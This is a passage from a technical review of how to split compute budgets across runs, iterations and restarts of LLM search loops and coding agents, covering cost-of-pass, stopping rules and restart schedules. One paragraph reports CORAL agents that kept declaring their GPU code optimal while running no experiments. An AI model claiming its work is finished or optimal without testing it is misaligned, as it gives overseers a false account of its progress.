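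The forty-run figures are not averages. In a pool of forty runs, the top run appears in $k/40$ of all groups of $k$, so it determines the best score in a quarter of the groups of ten, half of the groups of twenty, and the only group of forty. EvoX's 1.82 on Cloudcast is the highest score in one pool, and another forty runs might put a different method first. Oved and colleagues also drew the curves without each method's best runs, because a few lucky runs can hide the typical trend.

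To see how soon the rankings settle, the team resampled the runs 2,000 times and counted how often the order at a smaller budget differed from the order at the full budget. On every task, the two orders agreed reliably only after a large part of the budget had been spent. Adding runs increased agreement steadily, while adding iterations did so only late in the run. The test can't show that the final order is correct, because disagreement must fall to zero at the full budget, where the order is compared with itself. The study is good evidence against ranking methods by a single run, but much weaker evidence about which method is best with forty runs.

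A team also has no way to predict the best split beforehand and can find it from the grid only after paying for all the runs.

### Single calls against coding agents

In competitive programming, a run can be as short as one model call. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, used 216 problems from Codeforces, a contest site that judges submitted programs automatically. All the problems appeared after the release of the models they tested. They compared three ways of spending $2 per problem:

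- repeated independent calls, each of which wrote a complete program;
- one run of SWE-agent, which could write, run and debug programs in a terminal;
- three independent SWE-agent runs, each with a third of the money.

A problem counted as solved if the judge accepted any of the programs. At every budget up to $2, the single calls solved more problems than either agent set-up, for every model and in all three of the site's difficulty divisions.

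Even with caching, the cost of an agent run on one problem rose almost with the square of the number of calls. Single calls were also ahead when the researchers allowed each method the same number of calls, up to 50, so cost explains only part of their lead.

Dong and Shigida had GPT-4.1 classify the agents' failures. The most common category, at 19.3%, was an algorithm too slow for the problem. Another 7.4% were loops in which the agent kept adjusting the same wrong approach, and 7.0% were ineffective debugging. An agent in such a loop keeps spending money on the old algorithm, when a fresh call might choose a different one.

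The result applies to problems that fit in one prompt and have a judge that recognises a correct answer. Such problems give an agent little to explore. Dong and Shigida tested only one agent framework, and their models included o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, both well behind today's best. They do not extend their conclusion to software engineering.

### Which method to repeat

They also derive a rule for choosing between methods when runs are independent and either succeed or fail. If one run succeeds with probability $p$ and costs $c$, a budget of $B$ dollars buys $B/c$ runs. The probability that all of them fail is

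$$(1-p)^{B/c}=e^{-rB},\qquad\text{where}\qquad r=\frac{-\ln(1-p)}{c}.$$

A larger $r$ makes the chance of failure shrink faster with each dollar. Dong and Shigida prove that, with a large enough budget, the best plan is to spend everything on the method with the largest $r$. The failure probabilities of independent runs multiply, so their logarithms add. Each dollar spent on a method therefore contributes that method's $r$ to the exponent, regardless of how the other dollars are spent, so moving a dollar to a method with a larger $r$ always helps.

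The same rule can set the length of a run. An agent stopped after 10 calls has a different success probability and cost from one stopped after 20. The best stopping point is the one with the largest $r$, and any remaining money should go to new runs of that length.

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, use a more familiar measure, the expected cost of getting one correct solution. If each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds independently with probability $p$, the first success takes $1/p$ attempts on average, so the *cost-of-pass* is $c/p$. They estimate $p$ from repeated attempts at each problem, and $c$ from the average number of tokens, current prices and any extra fees.

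If no attempt succeeds, the estimated cost per success is infinite. For comparisons across a benchmark, Erol and colleagues therefore let a human expert take over any problem where that would be cheaper. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the expected cost per problem was $2.03 with OpenAI's o3-mini and $14.67 with GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini had cheaper tokens but left far more of the work to the expert. Both models are long out of date, but the results show that a model with cheaper attempts can cost more per success.

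Cost-of-pass and $r$ can disagree. Consider two invented methods:

| | Cheap method | Expensive method |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability per run | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Cost per run | $1 | $2.50 |
| Cost-of-pass, $c/p$ | $5 | $5 |
| $r$, per dollar | 0.223 | 0.277 |
| Chance of success with $10 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

Both methods cost an average of $5 per success, but the cheap method's spending varies more. It sometimes succeeds for $1 or $2, but it also more often needs over $10. A fixed budget cuts off those expensive cases. When $p$ is small, $-\ln(1-p)$ is nearly equal to $p$, so the two measures rank methods the same way.

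Cost-of-pass therefore suits someone who will keep paying until they get a solution, or who can carry savings across a long series of similar tasks, while the log-failure rule suits someone with a fixed sum to spend on one task.

### Where the rule fails

The proof assumes the number of runs can be a fraction. This is harmless when the budget buys dozens of runs but can give the wrong answer when it buys only a few. With $2, the cheap method above succeeds 36% of the time, while the expensive one can't complete a single run.

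Leftover money causes the same problem. If the expensive method cost $3 per run, its $r$ would be 0.231, still above the cheap method's 0.223. But $10 would buy only three runs, with an 87.5% chance of success, compared with 89.3% for ten cheap runs. Three expensive runs and one cheap one would do better than either, at 90%.

A more serious difficulty is that the rule assumes one problem with a known $p$, while success rates vary between problems. Suppose half of a benchmark's problems are geometry and half are algebra. One method solves geometry problems half the time and never solves algebra, and another does the reverse. If each run costs $1 and the budget is $2 per problem, two runs of the same method solve 37.5% of the benchmark on average, but one run of each solves 50%. Dong and Shigida acknowledge that a mixture of methods can be best in such cases. As with pass@k, a benchmark's average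 success rate can't be used as $p$, even with a single method.

### Steel rolling and runs of medium length

Very short runs can be a poor choice when each iteration builds on the last. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) used a search loop to write controllers for hot steel rolling. For each pass through the mill, a controller sets how much to flatten the slab, how fast to roll it and how long to wait before the next pass. The model, almost always Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote each controller as a Python program, and a simulator scored it on eight scenarios. The best controller from the search scored 55.5, compared with 41.0 for a simple hand-written one.

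The team made 52 runs of 1 to 30 iterations each, 730 iterations in total. For every run length, it collected the best scores that runs had reached by that point. Because the runs were independent, the probability that all of them stay below a given score is the product of their separate probabilities. The team used this to calculate the expected best score for any split of the budget, including mixtures of long and short runs.

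With a budget of 40 iterations, forty one-iteration runs had an expected best score of 36.4, compared with 45.4 for the best way of splitting the budget into runs. Across the budgets tested, up to 160 iterations, runs of 10 or 20 iterations stayed within 0.3 points of the best split. At all but the smallest budgets, runs of 5 iterations were 1.5 to 3.3 points behind the best split, and runs of 30 were 0.8 to 2.4 points behind.

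Within the middle range, run length hardly mattered. Two runs of 10 iterations scored 40.8 and one run of 20 scored 40.6, a difference well within sampling error. The evidence against single-iteration runs is much stronger than the evidence for any exact length.

Of the 52 runs, 35 ended before their planned length, and these were mostly runs that were doing badly. The figures for long runs therefore come from better-than-average runs, which should bias the comparison in their favor. When Siboni and colleagues used only the 17 runs that reached their planned length, runs of 30 iterations fell further behind, as expected. All the results come from one task and essentially one model, so they don't support a general recommendation of 10 to 20 iterations.

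Even on this task, the best length depended on the goal. The team calculated how many iterations it would take to reach a given score by restarting every $L$ iterations:

$$\frac{\text{expected iterations used in a run capped at } L}{\text{probability of reaching the score within } L}.$$

This is cost-of-pass measured in iterations instead of dollars. The best $L$ ranged from 12 to 24 depending on the target score, and nobody would know the best value at the start of a new project.

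In 1993, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman published a restart schedule that doesn't require guessing the best run length. Its run lengths follow the pattern 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on, multiplied by a chosen unit, so most runs are short and a few are long. The expected time to success is at most a logarithmic factor worse than restarting at the best fixed length. With a unit of five iterations, simulated searches needed 1.1 to 1.8 times as many iterations as the best fixed length. With a unit of one, the ratio rose to as much as 2.8 because too much of the budget went to single-iteration runs.

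The team also ran two real searches of 160 iterations on this schedule. In one, later runs could see the best controllers from earlier runs. Their median score was higher than in the other search (43.2 compared with 34.4), but their best score was lower (48.3 compared with 51.6). One search of each kind proves little, but sharing earlier solutions could well have this effect, because it makes runs better on average and more alike.

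### Why splitting helps real models

For an ideal searcher, splitting the budget would never be an advantage. JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, prove this for three puzzles that a model explores through a limited number of queries:

- In HillSearch, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve, which has one tall, narrow peak and several lower ones.
- In TreeSearch, it looks for the most valuable node in a tree. Some branches start with high values but barely improve, while others start low and end high.
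- In MaxSatSearch, it sets 15 variables to true or false to satisfy as many hidden conditions as possible. One condition on four of the variables counts for two thirds of the score.

The best possible single run of 48 queries is at least as good as the best of four runs of 12, because the single run could make exactly the same queries and find the same best answer. In TreeSearch, a query must be next to a part of the tree that the model has already explored, but all four runs start from the root, so one run can still cover everything they covered.

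Real models did not behave like this ideal searcher. The table gives their average score, out of a maximum of 1, over ten model settings (seven models, three of them also tested with more reasoning). The last column gives the score of a simple search program a few lines long.

| Puzzle | 1 run of 48 | 2 of 24 | 3 of 16 | 4 of 12 | Simple program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HillSearch | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
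| TreeSearch | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| MaxSatSearch | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

Splitting lowered the score in only 8 of the 90 individual comparisons, perhaps because a new run has a chance of starting somewhere better. In the records of failed HillSearch runs, a model would find a low peak and spend most of its remaining queries nearby. In failed TreeSearch runs, it would follow one branch to the end even when the values had stopped rising.

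Periodic summaries can also get a run out of such a trap without a restart. The researchers replaced the conversation with a summary at regular intervals and let the same run continue. With the best number of summaries, a small Qwen model improved from 0.33 to 0.62 on HillSearch, from 0.71 to 0.82 on TreeSearch and from 0.45 to 0.66 on MaxSatSearch. However, the summaries did more than shorten the conversation. The one for HillSearch listed unexplored intervals and included a question about whether the previous agent had got stuck.

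JafariRaviz and colleagues built these puzzles to contain traps, so we can't assume gains of the same size on ordinary tasks. The models were also small or had little room to reason. The strongest, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, gained less on MaxSatSearch. Two runs beat one on three of the puzzle's four versions, but four runs never did. This fits the AI Security Institute's finding that newer models gain less from splitting a budget.

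### When a longer run is worth it

On a pass-or-fail task, if a short run succeeds with probability $q$, the chance that at least one of two independent short runs succeeds (pass@2) is $2q-q^2$. A single run of twice the length and cost is a better use of the budget only if its chance of success is higher than that. If a short run succeeds 10% of the time, the longer one has to succeed more than 19% of the time, so doubling the length must almost double the chance of success.

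Many searches fail this test because most of their progress comes early. JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that if the chance of success grows as a power of the budget with an exponent below 1, splitting the budget helps whenever it is below some threshold. For example, if the chance of success grows as the square root of the budget, two half-length runs are better than one full-length run as long as each half-length run succeeds less than 59% of the time.

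That assumption fails when a task needs a minimum amount of work before it can succeed. In the AI Security Institute's software tests, for example, ten runs did better than one only when the budget was large.

A long run also has an advantage when it can keep improving a working solution. In *Frontier-Eng*, Chi, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave OpenEvolve, with the open model GPT-OSS-120B, a budget of 256 iterations on each of ten engineering tasks. Every run started from a working design. Scores are relative to the best result that any split of the budget achieved on each task.

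| Runs × iterations | 1 × 256 | 2 × 128 | 4 × 64 | 8 × 32 | 16 × 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative score | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

Chi and colleagues conclude that a fixed budget is better spent on one long run than on several shorter ones. Their comparison between one run and sixteen supports this, but four runs scored only 1% less than one, and the team gives no margin of error. Anyone worried about a single unlucky run could have used four with little loss in score.

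A restart gives up a run's progress in exchange for a new choice of approach, which could reconcile these results. In the steel experiment, that progress was valuable. In 14 of the 15 runs in the search without shared solutions, the best controller came after the first one, so stopping after a single iteration would have lost most of the benefit. In the Codeforces experiment, an agent with the wrong algorithm had little progress worth keeping.

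A single task can require both trying new approaches and refining an existing one. The circle-packing run that kept writing layouts by hand for 437 generations needed a new approach, but a run that has already found the right kind of solver needs more iterations to improve it. One compromise is to explore many branches while most of the token budget remains, then focus increasingly on the promising ones as it runs down. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026) describes a method that does this.

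## When do further iterations stop paying?

A team can decide after each step whether to pay for the next one, using what it has learned from the run so far. Fixing the run's length in advance ignores that information. Another step is worthwhile only if it offers more expected gain per dollar than the best alternative, either starting a fresh run or stopping.

Suppose each point of score is worth $v$ dollars. Let $\Delta_{\text{run}}$ be the expected gain in the best score from continuing, at a cost of $c_{\text{run}}$, and let $\Delta_{\text{new}}$ and $c_{\text{new}}$ be the same quantities for a fresh run. The team should continue while

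$$\frac{v\,\Delta_{\text{run}}}{c_{\text{run}}}\;>\;\max\!\left(\frac{v\,\Delta_{\text{new}}}{c_{\text{new}}},\;1\right).$$

The 1 is the value of a dollar left unspent. If the team can't use the money for anything else, only the comparison with a fresh run matters. On Wang's graph task, for example, adding a second agent was worth more than giving the first another six hours. The gains from continuing and from starting fresh should both be measured over several steps, since a single step may only prepare for a later improvement.

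The hard part is estimating the gains. Two classical results do so for special cases.

### Independent runs: stop at a fixed score

In 1979 the economist Martin Weitzman studied a searcher who pays to open boxes, each with a prize drawn from a known distribution, and keeps the best prize found. Independent runs of a search loop fit this description. If the best score so far is $b$ and the next run will score $X$, the searcher should stop once

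$$v\cdot E[\max(X-b,\,0)]\;\le\; c,$$

that is, once the expected improvement is worth no more than the cost of a run. For normally distributed scores with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected improvement is $\sigma[\varphi(z)-z(1-\Phi(z))]$, where $z=(b-\mu)/\sigma$ and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the standard normal density and distribution function.

Suppose a run costs $20, scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and each point is worth $10. The next run must then add at least two points on average to cover its cost. If the best score so far is 50, the next run would add an average of 3.99 points, worth about $40. If the best score is 55, it would add 1.98 points, worth slightly less than $20, so the searcher should stop at a best score of about 55.

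About 31% of runs score that high, so the search takes 3.2 runs and costs $64 on average. The average final score is 61.4, which is worth $549 after costs. The best plan with a fixed number of runs is to make three, which is worth $525.

The number of runs already made does not affect the rule. A searcher whose best score is 52 should pay for another run whether that score came from one run or ten. If the distribution is known, ten poor results are bad luck and give no reason to stop.

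Each method has its own threshold, and Weitzman proved that the searcher should try the method with the highest threshold first. For example, a second method that also costs $20 per run, with a mean of 48 and a standard deviation of 20, has a threshold of about 66. It is the better choice despite its lower average because the searcher keeps the best score, so a bad run loses only the $20 fee.

*Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) applies Weitzman's problem to repeated answers from one model. It notes that the distribution of the model's scores, which is unknown in practice, can only be learned by sampling. No single stopping rule can stay within a fixed margin of the ideal one for every possible distribution, because any sample may miss a rare but enormous score. Like pass@k, the paper's stopping rule applies to whole runs, not to the iterations of an evolutionary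 search.

### Giving up on an unfinished run

Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman asked in 1993 when to abandon a run that has not yet succeeded. If $T$ is the step at which a run succeeds, and every run stops at step $t$ at the latest, the average number of steps per success is

$$\frac{E[\min(T,t)]}{P(T\le t)}.$$

They proved that if these probabilities are known, the best plan is to use the cutoff with the lowest ratio every time. Siboni and colleagues used the same ratio for steel rolling.

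Suppose a run succeeds at step 10 with probability 0.3 and at step 50 with a further probability of 0.2. With a cutoff of 10, every run takes 10 steps, so the average is $10/0.3$, or 33 steps per success. With a cutoff of 50, a run takes $0.3\times10+0.7\times50=38$ steps on average, which gives $38/0.5=76$ steps per success. The worst cutoff in between is 49, at 124 steps per success, because runs that haven't succeeded by step 10 continue for another 39 steps and stop one step before any more of them can succeed.

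Restarting helps here because a run that has not succeeded by step 10 has only a 29% chance of succeeding in another 40 steps, whereas four fresh runs of 10 steps have a 76% chance of producing a success. *Exploiting Heavy Tails in Training Times of Multilayer Perceptrons* (2007) shows that, in general, restarting can help if the expected remaining time at some point in a run is longer than the expected time of a fresh run. *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts* (2017) explains that this often happens when running times are heavy-tailed, meaning that very long runs are fairly common.

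Language-model agents may not have such tails. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, found that the number of tokens an agent needs to solve a given task varies little on a logarithmic scale. A cutoff below the usual number would then produce almost no successes. *SEAR* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents that write robot programs. One long session beat the best of three short ones when a short session would have ended before the model's first success.

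When the probabilities are unknown, the universal sequence that the steel-rolling team tried (1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on) spreads the steps across many run lengths. Every two runs of a given length are followed by one run twice as long, so each length gets about the same total number of steps. According to *Restart Strategy Selection using Machine Learning Techniques* (2009), no other universal schedule improves on its logarithmic guarantee by more than a constant factor.

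The choice of unit still matters. In the example above, the sequence takes about 41 steps per success with a unit of ten steps, not much more than the ideal 33. With a unit of one step it takes about 213, because the first run of 16 steps comes only after 64 steps of runs that are too short to succeed.

Even with the guarantee, the sequence can also do worse than never restarting, as *Choosing restart strategy at partial knowledge of process statistics* (2023) points out. *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019) tested a solver for logical satisfiability problems. A tuned cutoff was on average 2.7 times as fast as the universal sequence, but only 1.06 times as fast as not restarting. *Grammatical Evolution with Restarts for Fast Fractal Generation* (2008) found that the sequence took about twice as long as the best fixed cutoff in an evolutionary search for programs that draw fractals.

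### Why a flat curve is weak evidence

Most teams have neither set of probabilities and look at the best-so-far curve instead. But a flat stretch is normal even in a healthy search. If each iteration has a 2% chance of an improvement, a run of 50 iterations has a 36% chance of bringing none. After 50 flat iterations, the chance of improvement per iteration could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence.

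Flat stretches also grow longer as a search goes on. Suppose a team draws 200 independent candidates with no tied scores. Whatever the distribution of scores, the best candidate is equally likely to be in the first hundred or the second, so half of these searches make no progress in the second hundred. Under plain sampling, a single run's slope at the cap (the gain from the last doubling of the budget) would therefore be zero half the time.

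The curve also doesn't show why progress has stopped. Ellis and Castro's GAMBLe framework, published in June 2026, separates the possible causes. It is named after the parts of a search: a generator (the model or models that write candidates), an assessor (the evaluator), a mechanism (the procedure that chooses what goes into each prompt), a budget, and the landscape of possible solutions and their scores.

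The framework's central proof compares two runs that start with the same score and have the same best score, $w$, after two steps. One reaches $w$ at the first step and the other at the second. The proof assumes that different histories can lead to different prompts, that different prompts change the distribution of the next candidate, and that the evaluator's scores reflect this change above $w$. Under these assumptions, the two runs have different distributions for their next best score. Since $w$ alone doesn't determine that distribution, the sequence of best scores is not a Markov process.

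The assumptions do most of the work in this proof, but they are reasonable for a loop that shows the model its earlier candidates. The proof does not establish how large the difference is. Ellis and Castro then distinguish five situations, defined relative to a target score:

| Limiting factor | What is happening | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | No prompt would make the model reach the target | Change the model |
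| Mechanism | The model could reach the target, but the search never builds the right prompt | Change the search method |
| Budget | The search would reach the target with more iterations | Spend more |
| Assessor | Candidates differ in quality but receive the same score | Make the scoring finer |
| None (saturated) | The score is close to the best this set-up can reach | Stop |

All five can produce the same flat curve, yet more iterations are the remedy in only one of them.

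Ellis and Castro made more than 760 runs of up to 60 iterations each, with 12 generators, three mechanisms and three programming problems. One problem was to pack shapes made of joined squares into a small rectangle. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, finished at about 44 points with every mechanism, which suggests that the generator limited the score. Other generators reached 82. The mechanism mattered far more for Claude Opus 4.6, whose median was 21.5 with a simple greedy search, 46 points higher with EvoX and 5 points lower with AdaEvolve.

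On a path-finding puzzle, all 286 runs scored zero, although the models wrote more than 120,000 programs and many of them reasoned correctly about part of the task. The evaluator gave no credit for a path that broke any rule, so a nearly correct path scored the same as a completely wrong one. Ellis and Castro recommend adding partial credit before changing anything else, but they did not test it.

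The diagnosis requires a team to change one component, make several additional runs and compare the results. Even then, the team cannot rule out a breakthrough at iteration 200 after seeing only 60 iterations.

### Gains per token in long sessions

Comparing a long session with plain sampling gives a more informative test than checking whether its curve still rises. Mang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Still Beat Agents in the Long Horizon*, derive a reference line for this. If one searcher draws $k_a$ independent candidates and another draws $k_b$ from the same distribution, the first has the better result with probability

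$$\frac{k_a}{k_a+k_b}.$$

A searcher with twice as many draws as its rival wins two comparisons out of three, however large the numbers. On an Elo scale, which converts win rates into ratings as in chess, every doubling of the draws adds the same number of points, so the rating for plain sampling rises in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of spending. An agent whose rating rises more slowly than this line uses its extra tokens less efficiently than plain sampling would.

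Two agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, each had five 24-hour trials on a two-week programming contest from 2022, with up to 100 million tokens per trial. The agents improved quickly for the first few hours but were gaining more slowly than the reference line by the end. The best human contestants kept improving for days and overtook them. This contrast is somewhat exaggerated because the researchers chose the humans by final ranking, which favours people who improved late. The experiment also covers only one task.

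A later study by the same group, *When Agents Slow Down*, reaches a similar conclusion. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as finding that coding agents at first improve faster than independent sampling but fall behind it as sessions get longer, so several shorter sessions can beat one long session on the same budget.

Zhang and colleagues also describe an extreme case. CORAL, a multi-agent system, had a budget of a billion tokens to write GPU code, and its last improvement came at 231 million. After that, the agents kept declaring their solutions optimal. In 98% of the last 1,500 sessions they used no tools, so they ran no experiments. CORAL restarted the agents, but each one resumed the conversation in which it had decided to stop. The lack of further improvement is therefore weak evidence that no better program existed.

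Long sessions also waste tokens. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) ranked attempts at the same large software task by token use. In the lowest fifth, 11.3% of attempts passed, compared with 8.3% in the highest fifth. This does not prove that extra tokens do harm, because an agent in trouble tends to keep working; one made 877 identical tool calls in a row.

A slow start can also be misleading, because a method that trails early may finish ahead. Zhang and colleagues' own system, which gives each agent a fresh context for every task, trailed the best rival on all four of their large software tasks at 175 million tokens but led on all four at 700 million. Each method ran only once on each task, so chance may explain part of that reversal, but stopping at a quarter of the budget would have produced a different winner.

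### Dry spells and headroom

*Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of stalled runs. It covers 665 runs on AutoLab, a set of 36 research-engineering tasks, and 724 runs on FrontierSWE, a set of large software projects. Both benchmarks score intermediate submissions. The team compared runs of the same model on the same task at the same elapsed time, so differences in task difficulty or model ability could not explain the results.

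A longer dry spell (time without a new best score) predicted a lower chance of improvement. On FrontierSWE, the odds of a new best in the next step fell by 26% each time the dry spell doubled in length. On AutoLab they fell by 8%, which could be chance. The dry spell did not predict the size of the next improvement, which depended on *headroom*, the distance between a run's best score and a reference level for the task. When a run was 10 points behind its sibling runs, its next improvement was 6.5 points larger on AutoLab and 8.7 points larger on FrontierSWE.

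In one example, two AutoLab runs had each used 35% of their budget and had gone about equally long without progress. The run with 65 points gained another 22.7, and the run with 91 gained 1.0. A rule that stops runs after a fixed period without progress would have treated them alike.

Expected gain is the chance of an improvement multiplied by its size. Suppose a stalled run has a 4% chance of gaining 20 points in the next step, and a run that is still improving has a 10% chance of gaining 2. The stalled run has the higher expected gain, 0.8 points against 0.2. Zheng and colleagues prove a version of this result. When headroom is large enough, continuing is better even if the run has stalled, and when it is small enough, stopping is better even right after an improvement. The time since the last improvement can change the decision only when headroom is between these two levels.

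They then tested several stopping rules by replaying the recorded runs. They cut each run off where the rule would have stopped it and used another recorded run of the same model for each restart.

| Rule | Compared with | AutoLab (points) | FrontierSWE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart when the agent quits early | A single run with the same time allowance | +4.4 | +3.5 |
| Restart after a dry spell as well | Restarting only when the agent quits | −4.6 | −11.5 |
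| Replace a working run at 10% of the budget | Letting it continue | −5.8 | −5.1 |
| Stop when headroom is too small | Best tuned simple rule at equal agent time | +5.9 | +5.4 |

The first gain from restarting comes from using leftover time. Two thirds of AutoLab runs ended because the agent stopped, typically after about a third of its budget and right after submitting work. Restarting the agent used another 20% to 26% of a task's budget. At equal agent time, restarting matched the best tuned split on AutoLab and beat it by 9.6 points on FrontierSWE.

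The headroom rule needs a reference level. Zheng and colleagues used other models' final scores on the same task, which don't exist for a new problem. Using the maximum possible score instead still gave 2.4 points on AutoLab, but it did not work on FrontierSWE, where scores are far below the maximum. The rule may also be little help to anyone seeking a record, because catching up with other runs is different from surpassing them all.

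### Is a partial attempt worth keeping?

Restarting a coding agent would clearly help if its first steps showed that it was going to fail. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether early steps predict failure, using 147,002 recorded attempts to fix software bugs. They trained several models to predict success from an attempt's first 20,000 tokens.

Such predictors can rank attempts well just by recognising the bug, if the agent nearly always fixes one bug and nearly always fails on another. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore also compared successful and failed attempts at the same bug. Their predictors scored between 0.48 and 0.51, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. With the most heavily tested agent, the score rose to only 0.54 at 40,000 tokens, by which point much of the money had been spent.

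The next table shows the results of replaying restarts with a total of 75,000 tokens per bug. The "predicted" rule restarted the lowest-scoring half of the attempts at 20,000 tokens, and the random rule restarted the same number.

| Agent and model | Continue (% solved) | Restart at random (% solved) | Restart as predicted (% solved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.2 | 42.0 | 41.5 |
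| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.7 | 18.7 | 20.7 |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.2 | 19.4 | 20.2 |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1 | 36.4 | 35.8 |

Continuing also did better, at lower cost, in 216 of the 224 combinations of agent, budget and threshold. With Qwen3.5, the predictor did beat random restarts, but mainly by not restarting attempts on easy bugs rather than by identifying bad attempts.

This is consistent with the finding that splitting a budget often helps. Splitting 75,000 tokens into two planned runs of 37,500 gives two complete attempts, while restarting at 20,000 tokens abandons the first attempt and leaves 55,000 tokens for the second.

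*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) measured the value of partial work on mathematics problems with two small models. In all nine cases where total tokens matched exactly, continuing the model's own partial solution beat starting again. But in most cases, the earlier work just saved tokens. Only one of 178 combinations of problem and model met Bulut's test for a partial solution with value that fresh attempts could not match.

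Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, found that some attempts are worth abandoning. They took 47 failed attempts to fix software bugs, restored the computer's state at many points in each, and let the agent continue from each point many times. The share of these continuations that succeeded estimates the value of continuing from that point. Their rule is to restart when a fresh run with the remaining budget has a success rate at least 10 percentage points higher than continuing.

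On recorded data, this rule raised expected success from 44% to 57%. In 240 real restarts, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued. The largest drop in value usually came early, about 28% of the way through the attempt, and often when the agent was only reading files. When language models read the transcripts and marked the first mistake, restarting there lowered expected success by 3 to 8 points.

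However, measuring one attempt took about 331 continuations, far more than a restart could save. Shen and colleagues also selected failed attempts on tasks the agent sometimes solved, and assumed their rule would never interrupt a successful run. Their experiment shows how much a perfect signal would help, but Srinivasan's shows that the low-compute signals tested so far don't provide it.

### A controller that takes cost into account

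CostAda applies the marginal rule inside a single search. It divides the candidates into groups called frontiers and chooses after every step which group to develop next. Zhang, Liu and colleagues designed it because earlier adaptive methods reward progress regardless of its cost (*Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility*, 2026).

After each step, CostAda gives the group a credit of

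$$u=\frac{\lambda g+(1-\lambda)\,\delta}{1+\lambda\ln(1+\tilde c)}.$$

Here $g$ is the relative improvement in the overall best score, $\delta$ is the improvement in the group's own best, and $\tilde c$ is the cost of the step as a multiple of a reference cost. The weight $\lambda$ is the fraction of the budget already spent, with a small minimum in the denominator. Early on, a group can earn credit for improving its own best score, but later only a new overall best counts for much.

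The discount for cost is fairly mild. Suppose half the budget is gone and two steps each improve both scores by 0.03, one at the reference cost and the other at six times that cost. The first earns a credit of 0.022 and the second 0.015, about two thirds as much. Dividing gain by cost would give the second step only a sixth as much credit as the first.

CostAda refines the best programs more in groups with high recent credit and uses more varied starting points in groups with low credit. It chooses the next group by adding recent overall gain, adjusted for cost, to a bonus for rarely tried groups. The bonus shrinks as the money runs out. When progress stalls or spending brings little gain, CostAda can also pay for a separate model call that suggests new tactics, but only if enough money remains to test them.

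The team compared CostAda with AdaEvolve and EvoX on eight problems, with a budget of $1 per run for GLM-5 and $5 for GPT-5.4. The table shows three-run averages for three of the problems.

| Problem | Model | AdaEvolve | EvoX | CostAda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | GLM-5 | 2.562 | 2.572 | 2.631 |
| Circle packing | GPT-5.4 | 2.620 | 2.585 | 2.625 |
| Heilbronn triangle | GLM-5 | 0.0303 | 0.0220 | 0.0314 |
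| Heilbronn triangle | GPT-5.4 | 0.0307 | 0.0263 | 0.0330 |
| Signal processing | GLM-5 | 0.639 | 0.650 | 0.722 |
| Signal processing | GPT-5.4 | 0.718 | 0.677 | 0.767 |

CostAda had the best average score in all 16 combinations of problem and model. In 13 of them, it matched the stronger competing method's final score with half the budget or less. On circle packing with GLM-5, most of its lead came from avoiding bad runs, since the best of the three AdaEvolve runs reached 2.622.

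Sixteen wins out of sixteen are unlikely to be luck, but with only three runs per setting, the size of each gain is uncertain. The budget covers model calls but not the evaluator, and the comparison does not include plain sampling. CostAda also has no rule for judging when a search has gone on long enough. It stops when the budget runs out or after 100 iterations.

### Tuning a stopping rule also uses budget

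Every stopping rule of this kind has settings to choose. CostAda has at least six fixed constants, and even a rule that simply stops after too many iterations without improvement needs a threshold. Suppose a team tries ten cutoffs on the test task, with three runs per cutoff at $30 per run, and then reports one more run at the best cutoff. That result cost $930 rather than $30, so it is unfair to compare it with a rival method that had a $30 budget.

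Replaying recorded runs avoids most of the expense of testing several stopping thresholds, but choosing the one with the highest score still overstates how good it is. If seven thresholds are equally good and each measured score has an independent random error of two points, the one with the highest score will look about 2.7 points better than it is. Replayed thresholds share the same runs, so their errors overlap, which reduces the bias but does not remove it.

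Zheng and colleagues checked for this by choosing settings for their headroom rule and its rivals on half of the tasks and testing them on the other half. Across 200 random splits, the rule's average lead was 6.3 points on AutoLab and 5.5 on FrontierSWE, about the same as before. Zhang, Liu and colleagues used the same settings for all eight of their problems, which prevents tuning to each problem separately. The settings could still be tuned to the eight as a set, and only a test on new problems would properly check for that.

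## Does elaborate search beat plain sampling at equal cost?

In the IBM team's equal-token comparison, evolutionary search led plain sampling by 6.9% on average, and most of that lead came from one geometry problem. In February 2026, Gideoni and colleagues reported a comparison of published search systems with two baselines, each short enough for a single Python file. At least one baseline matched or beat the published system in every field they tried.

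### Two baselines in a single file

The first baseline is plain sampling. The second, *sequential conditioned sampling*, adds a small memory. On mathematical problems it worked as follows:

1. Draw 20 programs from the task description and run them.
2. Draw 20 more. For each one, pick three working programs at random from the previous generation and add them to the prompt with their scores.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are ten generations.
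4. Forget everything and start again.

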